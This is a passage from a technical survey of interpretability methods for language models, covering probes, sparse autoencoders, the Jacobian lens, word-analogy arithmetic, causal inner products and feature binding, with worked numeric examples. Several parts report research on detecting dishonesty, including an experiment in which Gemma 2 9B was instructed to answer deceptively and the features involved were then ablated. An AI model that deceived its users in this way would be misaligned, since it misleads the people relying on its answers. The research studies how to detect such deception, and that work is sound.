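Probes sometimes need only a few positive examples of a concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. With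 50 or more positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so these results may not carry over to subtler concepts.

### Control tasks, and whether the model uses the information

A probe can reach high accuracy because of what it learned in training, even if the model doesn't represent the feature. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate up to 4,097 points in general position whatever their labels, so perfect accuracy on a small training set isn't evidence that the model represents the feature. Accuracy on new texts is better evidence, but a probe for parts of speech could still do well by memorising which words are nouns.

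*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives each word type a random label. For example, "cat" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 93% on the control would provide almost no evidence about grammar.

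Control tasks don't show whether a probe has learned the intended concept or another that often occurs with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested a bracket was, even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions they used barely changed the models' behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which studies relations between specific and general concepts, found that the gap between decoding and causal influence depends on the model. Two Llama models did fairly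 well on tests of both. Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy, but changing the directions only weakly affected its predictions.

A probe can detect a concept that accounts for very little of the activation vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs the activation vector from known properties, the reverse of probing. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a normal probe could still detect speech sounds, but they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

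### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means need a concept that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large number of activation vectors, in two steps:

z = ReLU(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first step, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list z of non-negative numbers, one per dictionary entry. The second, the decoder, adds up the columns of D, each multiplied by its number in z, and a fixed offset c. In the original version, training minimises the average of

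|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

Each entry's row in U serves as a probe vector, and its column in D estimates a representation vector, as in Garg and colleagues' account. Shi and colleagues call the entries latents rather than features because they may not match the network's own features.

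The penalty on z affects which directions the autoencoder learns. Take the activation vector (2.6, 0.8), with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1. A dictionary with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it with coefficients 2 and 1, which sum to 3. A dictionary with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses 2.6 and 0.8, which sum to 3.4. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller.

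The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so the method suits features in superposition. But the encoder computes each entry's activation with a single dot product and a threshold, so interference that exceeds the threshold activates the wrong entries.

The penalty also makes every value too small. If a single entry is active and its true value is z, the loss is lowest at z − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a value of 1 becomes 0.9. Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the largest few numbers in z.

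In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and, separately, Cunningham and others showed that people can interpret many of the entries in these dictionaries. In 2024, researchers applied the method to much larger models. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary of 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were ever active, and one of 16 million for GPT-4. Training Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Many researchers hoped at the time that the entries were the models' real units.

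### What the dictionaries get wrong

Makelov and others, whose work Shi and colleagues review, showed that feature splitting, in which several dictionary entries share one feature, can lower the loss even when the feature has no finer parts. They generated points around two centres in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A random dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, because more entries allow a closer fit to each point.

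In absorption, a general entry fails to activate when a more specific one does. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have orthogonal representation vectors of length 1. An accurate dictionary activates both entries on "short", with values that sum to 2. A dictionary can reconstruct the activation equally well with one entry that points along the sum of the two vectors and has a value of only √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" entry then does not activate on "short". Chanin and others found this in Gemma 2 2B, where the entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" and an entry specific to that word carried the information about its first letter. Removing the specific entry sharply lowered the model's score for the correct letter, while removing any other entry had little effect.

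Absorption doesn't depend on superposition, since the two vectors here are orthogonal. Absorption makes an entry's description misleading, because the examples that activate the entry most can all fit the description while many other examples that fit it don't activate the entry. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. For first-letter features, this cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered the share of variance explained by two percentage points. However, the design assumes a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, which the model may not have.

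A dictionary that is too small has the opposite problem and merges features that often occur together. The entries therefore depend on the chosen dictionary size, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues against treating them as the model's basic units. Shi and colleagues describe one of the paper's tests, in which a second autoencoder took the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary as input. It explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own entries per column, which suggests that many of the supposed units are combinations.

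All the dictionaries also leave part of the activation vector unexplained. Engels and others fitted a curve for the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

0.186 + 2.708 ÷ n^0.317

where n is the number of entries. This gives about 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million. The 19% that remains for an infinitely large dictionary is an extrapolation, but the error is clearly not just noise, because a linear function of the activation vector can predict part of it.

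Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions either. Korznikov and others generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. TopK autoencoders found 99.9% in the same setting, so the failure depends on the design. On a real model, dictionaries with partly random, untrained weights scored almost as well as normal ones on some standard tests. In a test of how well a language model could predict an entry's activity from a description, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. Tests that require controlling a specific behaviour with a few edits separate trained from random dictionaries more clearly.

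A more practical problem is that an autoencoder produces a lot of output, because it lists active entries for every token. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports an experiment that averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model judge chose the resulting entries 77% of the time as the better description of the whole turn. They were less accurate for picking out one turn among ten (74% compared with 95%).

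### Autoencoders against plain probes

If dictionary entries match the model's concepts, they should make it easier to detect a concept from little or poor data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then added this method to a set of ordinary methods, used validation data to choose among them, and checked whether the results were better than with the ordinary methods alone.

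The autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Results were similar with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. One of them, built to detect the phrase "living room", relied partly on an entry for scientific equipment. Keeping only its most relevant entry improved its AUC by 0.024.

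Newer autoencoders have narrowed the gap on some tests. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaces the encoder's dot product with a score based on cosine similarity. On eight tasks that allow only one entry, accuracy rose from 0.667 to about 0.81 with equally good reconstruction. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older autoencoders on a standard benchmark but did only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

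In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between pairs of concepts such as positive sentiment and science. The probes' performance held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, and they identified concepts better than the autoencoders did until it reached 0.9. Identifying one concept as well as possible from an autoencoder's dictionary generally took about ten entries. Of the autoencoders, the one trained on differences between pairs of inputs worked best on correlated concepts.

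A plain probe is therefore the better first choice for a concept that someone can name and label. Autoencoders were mainly meant to suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for, and these comparisons don't test that use.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector measures how strongly an activation vector disposes the model to produce that token, now or later in the text. The method needs neither labels nor a trained dictionary.

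The method starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers pass the change on to the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

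Averaging matters because a single prompt's matrix also reflects how the model uses a concept in that context. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives a matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors, one per token.

In the invented model, the unembedding vectors were (1, 2) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "London". Suppose that raising the first entry at an early layer by 0.01 raises the first entry of the final vector by 0.01 on every prompt. It also raises the final vector's second entry by 0.02 on half the prompts and by nothing on the rest, so the average rise is 0.01. Changing the early layer's second entry changes only the final vector's second entry, by the same amount. The J-lens vector for "Paris" is then (1 × 1 + 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (3, 2), and the one for "London" is (2, 0).

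With these Jacobian lens vectors, an early activation of (1, 0) scores 3 for "Paris" and 2 for "London". The older logit lens applies the unembedding directly, which gives scores of 1 and 2, so "London" ranks first. It relies on early layers using the same directions as the last one. In practice, the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. A third technique, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output. Its readouts tend to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

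Those steps can show intermediate results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

A J-lens vector is a kind of probe vector, since its dot product with an activation vector gives a token's score. But it is computed from the effects of changing the activation rather than from correlations with labels, so it detects information that affects the output, at least on average and for small changes. The model may still write the concept along a different direction. An activation along one J-lens vector also raises the scores of all tokens with similar vectors.

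Vocabularies usually have far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions. They may span the whole space, in which case every activation vector can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways. The paper therefore considers only combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25, which is roughly how many are noticeably active at once. It also requires the coefficients to be non-negative, which rules out explanations in which one word's vector cancels part of another's. The J-space is the set of all such combinations. An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds a good combination by adding vectors one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left over, and readjusting the coefficients.

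The basic lens has vectors only for single tokens. It has no vector for "enzymes" if the tokenizer splits the word into "enz" and "ymes", and none for the many concepts that need a phrase. The paper describes extensions for longer expressions. The results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next token. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and other bookkeeping that the model doesn't put into words.

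### How far the methods agree

Methods that estimate different vectors can have a low cosine similarity without either being wrong. For "cat", the correct representation and probe vectors have a similarity of 0.8. The confounded difference of means, (1.3, 0.4), has a similarity of 0.96 with the representation vector but only 0.59 with the probe vector. High similarity between two methods also doesn't rule out a confound that they share.

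In real models, dictionary entries and probe vectors often agree only weakly. According to Shi and colleagues, Bal compared a published GPT-2 dictionary with probe vectors for 83 concepts and found an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for only seven. Some mismatch is expected because dictionary entries estimate representation vectors, which can differ from probe vectors. Splitting and absorption probably add to the mismatch.

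The directions found by the Jacobian lens also overlap little with those found by difference of means. The paper computes each concept vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt of the form "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens vectors captures a median of 6–7% of such a vector's variance, a cosine similarity of about 0.25. This small part nevertheless accounts for most of the vector's influence on which concept the model reports.

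The lens attaches words to directions, so it can help interpret a vector found by another method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) breaks a direction into a few J-lens vectors and also lists the tokens with the highest and lowest dot products with it. The list can include words that score highly only through overlap, so it is useful to have both.

### Testing a candidate direction

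The texts that activate a direction most strongly are poor evidence that it represents a concept. Bolukbasi and others asked people to find patterns in such texts for BERT, an older language model. People found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own axes and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A candidate direction should therefore first predict the concept on new texts clearly better than a random direction does. These texts should preferably come from a different source, with likely confounds balanced. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers also have to change the activations along it and check how the model's output changes.

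Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this second step in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a probe for truth in the model. They then ranked the entries of a sparse autoencoder by the dot product of each entry's column with the probe vector, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each entry. The top 100 entries in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

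When Tiwari and colleagues removed entries that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer changed on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many entries they removed. Removing the same number of entries that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and removing random entries changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes weren't a sign of general damage. When they ranked the entries on half the data and tested them on the other half, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, with changes of 12.2% for entries high on both lists, 8.5% for probe-only entries and 1% for random entries.

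In one test, removing the entries changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". This consistent shift suggests that the entries carry a specific signal. But the model didn't become more accurate, so removing them made it more likely to say "False" rather than more honest.

A direction that changes a model's behaviour may still detect the corresponding concept poorly. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) found that directions learned by fine-tuning steered models well but detected the corresponding concepts only slightly better than random directions. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer the model once training had adjusted the steering strength to the context.

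## Adding and subtracting concept vectors: analogies and composition

If features combine by addition, we should be able to add and subtract concepts. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took such vectors from a small language model trained on broadcast news and reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen".

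In vector arithmetic, an analogy between two pairs of words corresponds to a parallelogram. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "man", (1, 3) for "woman", (4, 1) for "king" and (4, 3) for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and so is the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle). Then king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3), which is "queen".

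With real vectors, no word's vector exactly equals the result, so the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" With their largest vectors, which had 1,600 entries, 39.6% of the answers were correct, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

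### Criticism of the analogy test

Most studies exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested vectors from the embedding model word2vec without this exclusion. For questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", vector arithmetic returned the third word ("king") 93% of the time and the second ("woman") 5% of the time.

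Changing the numbers shows how excluding words can hide a failure. Let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 1.5), "king" (5, 1) and "queen" (3, 1.5). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (5, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "king" and 0.985 with "queen". Once "king" is excluded, "queen" is the closest match, but only because it is the nearest remaining neighbour of "king". The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.5) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (−2, 0.5), so the four words are far from forming a parallelogram.

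Linzen measured how often this happens by ignoring the first two words and returning the third word's nearest neighbour, which got 70% of plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. Averaged over all 14 types of question, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the offsets do carry information, but less than the 60% score suggests.

Reversing the questions cut accuracy from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, although consistent offsets should work equally well in both directions. A constant offset can't be exactly right here, because if adding it to Chicago and to Springfield gave Illinois both times, the two cities would have the same vector. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though each country has only one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) likewise concludes that the offsets are usually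 too dissimilar for the arithmetic to work, though the vectors may still contain some regularity.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. GloVe, another embedding model, scored 75% on an early test, according to Lee and colleagues. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on that kind of test but only 28.5% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). They built BATS with 99,200 questions divided equally among 40 relations, whereas more than half of the earlier test's questions about meaning concerned countries and capitals.

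Gladkova and colleagues also report results for each relation for a model built directly from word counts. It scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 3% on parts and wholes (car and engine) and 0% on animals and their shelters (fox and den). It scored 25% on pairs of male and female words, the relation in the king and queen example.

Some of these failures come from estimating the offset from a single pair of words. Methods that learn from many pairs do considerably better, according to ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page of published results. Averaging over pairs helps, as it does in a difference of means, because differences unrelated to the concept partly cancel.

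### Parallelograms from word counts

Where a parallelogram does appear, statistics about which words occur near each other can explain it. Suppose "dress" is four times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also four times as common near "woman" as near "man". Suppose the two ratios also match for every other nearby word c. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word w and a nearby word c is

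PMI(w, c) = ln [P(w, c) ÷ (P(w) × P(c))]

where P(w, c) is the probability of finding them close together. PMI is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. Subtracting the PMI of "king" and "dress" from that of "queen" and "dress" leaves only the logarithm of the ratio, ln 4, or 1.39. The same subtraction for "woman" and "man" also gives 1.39.

Word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate pointwise mutual information. The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" therefore have the same dot product with the vector of every nearby word. If the nearby words' vectors span the space, the two differences must be equal, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

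*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) gives a proof with explicit error terms for cases where the ratios match only roughly. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) states the conditions in terms of word counts. Opposite sides of the shape formed by the four word vectors must have equal length, and the four points must also lie in one plane, which equal sides don't guarantee in a space with many dimensions.

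The two words in a pair needn't occur together for analogies to work. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes an experiment that removed from the data every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen". The analogies still worked, as the argument predicts, because the argument depends on how each word relates to all the others.

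### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

A large language model computes a new activation vector for a word in each context, but its unembedding vectors are fixed. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) used these fixed vectors to define what it means for a concept to be linearly represented. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept is linearly represented among the unembedding vectors if the differences for all its pairs point in the same direction. The differences may vary in length, so this condition is weaker than requiring the pairs to form parallelograms.

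As an earlier section showed, subtracting the unembedding vector of "king" from that of "queen" gives a probe vector for the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Adding this probe vector to the activation vector may also change other concepts, as in the cat and happy example.

A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of four words, with unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the difference between French and English is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the activation vector raises the log-odds of female by 1, but also raises those of French by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of female by 1 and leaves those of French unchanged, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.

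Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since all four combinations exist. The choices "English or French" and "English or Russian" are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. The vector for changing a concept must be orthogonal to the probe vector of every concept causally separable from it.

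A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which separable concepts are orthogonal. It has the form

⟨a, b⟩ = a · Mb

where M is a matrix. Park and colleagues use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For the four words above, M has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of the gender and language differences is then 0, whereas their ordinary dot product is 1. Multiplying the gender difference (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), the direction that changes gender alone. So the same matrix that makes separable concepts orthogonal also converts the vector for measuring a concept into the vector for changing it.

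The choice of M assumes that the value of one concept for a random word in the vocabulary gives no information about the value of a separable concept. For example, a French word should be no more likely than an English one to refer to a woman. Several matrices satisfy this assumption, and Park and colleagues pick a simple one without a principled reason to prefer it over the others.

Some choice is necessary because training doesn't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Doubling the first entry of every unembedding vector and halving the first entry of every activation vector would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but it would change the ordinary cosine similarities between the unembedding vectors.

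Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept, they compared each word pair's difference vector with the average of the other pairs' difference vectors. For 26 concepts, these vectors lined up much better than those from random word pairs. The exception was the relation between things and their parts, which had also done badly in word embeddings.

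Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal, apart from related ones such as different verb forms. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction didn't. Adding the converted gender vector in contexts like "Long live the" raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" against "king". As the vector got longer, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" was no longer among the top five.

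These results cover only the last layer and concepts that single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that some concepts, such as truthfulness, cannot be expressed by a pair of single tokens, and that one pair may fit several concepts.

### Orthogonality without meaning

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., follows up the work on the causal inner product by giving vectors to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". It predicts that the step from a general concept to a more specific one (from "animal" to "mammal", say) is orthogonal to the vector for the general concept. The results on two models, with more than 900 concepts, supported the theory. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong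 post, objects to both the causal inner product and the follow-up on the grounds that near-orthogonality may reveal nothing about concepts, since two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost orthogonal anyway.

The post repeated the analysis with concepts that shouldn't show the same pattern. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of about a hundred unrelated objects also gave the pattern, as did an untrained unembedding matrix. The causal inner product makes the pattern more likely because it is equivalent to rescaling the vectors until they vary equally in every direction, which pushes word vectors apart.

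One reply is that the orthogonality depends on using the correct parent. Lee and colleagues explain that Park and co-authors found the step from "animal" to "mammal" to be orthogonal to "animal", but that the result fails when a random vector replaces "animal". This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because any random vector would fail in this way. If "mammal" and a random vector r are orthogonal and have length 1, then (mammal − r) · r = 0 − 1 = −1, which gives a cosine similarity of −0.71.

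An invented category can also pass the test. Take three unrelated words with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the category's vector be their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The step from the category to the first word is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is exactly orthogonal to the category's vector. The word and the category have a cosine similarity of 0.58. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same orthogonality across model layers, with an average similarity of about 0.72 between parent and child. Such figures are convincing only if the parent's vector doesn't come from averaging its children's vectors.

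Better evidence comes from a prediction that random vectors wouldn't satisfy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in a hierarchy of concepts tend to occur together in text. Suppose the vectors for "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each have a dot product of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their group and 0.1 with the words in the other group. The contrast between animals and plants then has a strength (eigenvalue) of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the contrast between birds and fish has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. So the main directions of variation, ordered from strongest to weakest, should separate broad groups before narrower ones.

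Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The vectors therefore do contain a hierarchy, but ordinary word statistics are enough to produce it, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies or exactly orthogonal concepts.

### When a relation is linear

Inside a language model, a relation can be linear without being a constant offset. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

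o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation vector for a subject, such as "France", at a middle layer, and o is the final activation vector from which the model predicts the answer, "Paris". A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. They estimated W from the model's derivatives on eight examples of each relation. To test it, they used the map to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

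Across 25 factual relations, the success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training data. The success rate exceeded 90% once a relation's subject-answer pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. When a relation passed the threshold early in training, its linear map usually worked early too.

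The model can recall rare relations. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples. Edits with the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time, so the model probably computes many of these answers in some other way. However, the evidence is correlational, and models also recall frequent facts best.

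This result is compatible with the word analogies that still worked without any co-occurrences of the paired words. Gender affects which words appear near "king" in almost every context, so a model can learn the word's gender without seeing "king" and "queen" together. The name of a company's chief executive, which the linear maps handled badly, is an isolated fact that a model can learn only from texts that link the person to the company.

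*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* applies similar maps to hierarchies, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. It fits a separate map for each level and subject area and tests it on branches left out of training. For example, the maps for places were trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vectors identified the correct parent for 68% of places and 93% of organisations, compared with 41% and 35% when averaging the children's activations. Edits changed the predicted parent in 67% and 57% of cases. One edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player.

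The maps used only about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in the models tested. Hierarchies from different subject areas mostly occupied different dimensions but had a similar arrangement.

Vectors computed as differences of means can lose part of a hierarchy even when the model represents it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested them on mathematical structures such as groups and rings. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other, and the orthogonality between parents and children did not hold. Simple word statistics captured the closeness at least as well, but counting words gives the same result for the true statement "every field is a ring" and the false statement "every ring is a field". A probe on the model's activations could still detect whether a given object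 was an example of a given structure, which word statistics couldn't do.

### What a sum leaves out

Adding vectors has the same limitation. If a model represented "dog bites man" as dog + bites + man, then "man bites dog" would have the same vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar examples from arithmetic and logic, such as 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the general question of how a network links features to each other or to their roles. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys possible solutions.

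One solution multiplies each vector by a matrix that depends on its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1). Suppose matrix A copies the vector for the one who bites into the first two of four entries, and matrix B copies the vector for the one bitten into the last two. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "dog bites man" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "man bites dog". Random matrices would also work without giving each role its own entries, because they would make "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" nearly orthogonal. But having two roles doubles the number of features, which increases interference. Attention is similar in that each head multiplies what it takes from another token by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

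If models bind this way, a sparse autoencoder should find several vectors for the same concept, one for each role, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Removing one would leave the concept in place in its other roles.

Another solution uses the outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), with rows for the biter and columns for the bitten. Then "dog bites man" has a 1 in the first row and second column, while "man bites dog" has it in the second row and first column. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the table would have almost 17 million, so a network would have to compress it. Binding every feature with every other could also turn m features into m². This might explain why Bricken and colleagues found separate features for prepositions in scientific text and in text about poetry, but none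 for English prepositions in general. A related scheme for vectors of zeros and ones shuffles one vector and then marks where it differs from the other.

A transformer can also represent a relation across the vectors of several tokens. One token's vector could include a pointer to another token's position, or both vectors could contain the same identifier, a vector that serves only to link them. For example, if Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the vectors for "Ann" and "Paris" could contain one identifier and those for "Bob" and "Rome" another. A later layer could then find Ann's city by matching the identifier in "Ann" to the one in "Paris".

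Pointers and identifiers have the clearest support of these mechanisms in language models. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found a small subspace in which the vectors of linked tokens are similar, and work by Prakash and others, who found attention heads that seem to pass positions as pointers. The evidence for outer products was mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was largely negative, while recurrent networks showed some signs of them.

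Later studies suggest that the identifier often encodes order. Suppose a prompt says that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the model marks box B as the second box and the banana as the second fruit, whatever the objects are. A question about box B then retrieves the second fruit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that this order information occupies a low-dimensional subspace and influences which items the model links.

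*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models retrieve an item by order, through the word bound to it, and through a direct pointer to the item itself. It tested this by swapping parts of the activations between prompts with sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer and Mary fills a glass with wine". In the model it examined layer by layer, the tokens for the items carried the pointer in layers 6–12 and the order and bound-word signals in layers 12–19.

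Role-specific matrices are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" count as separate features, each with its own vector. Compressed outer products are also compatible if the roles are fixed and the compression is linear, because each role then acts on a concept's vector as a matrix would. Shared identifiers fit less well, because the vector that links Ann to Paris in one prompt may link a box to a banana in the next. A search for directions with a constant meaning could easily miss such a vector.

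## Features that need more than one direction

Word analogies rely on a fixed step, such as "woman" minus "man", that applies to many words. No fixed step can turn every day of the week into the next day. Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so if each step were the same vector v, 7v would be zero, and so would v.

In several language models, the vectors for the days lie roughly on a circle. Put Monday at (1, 0) and space the other days evenly, 360 ÷ 7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. Tuesday is then (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is about (−0.85, 0.19), and all seven steps add up to zero. A rotation moves every day to the next one by turning (x, y) into

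(0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

This is a matrix multiplication, so "the next day" is still a linear relation, like the maps from countries to capitals, but it isn't a constant offset.

### A test for features that don't split

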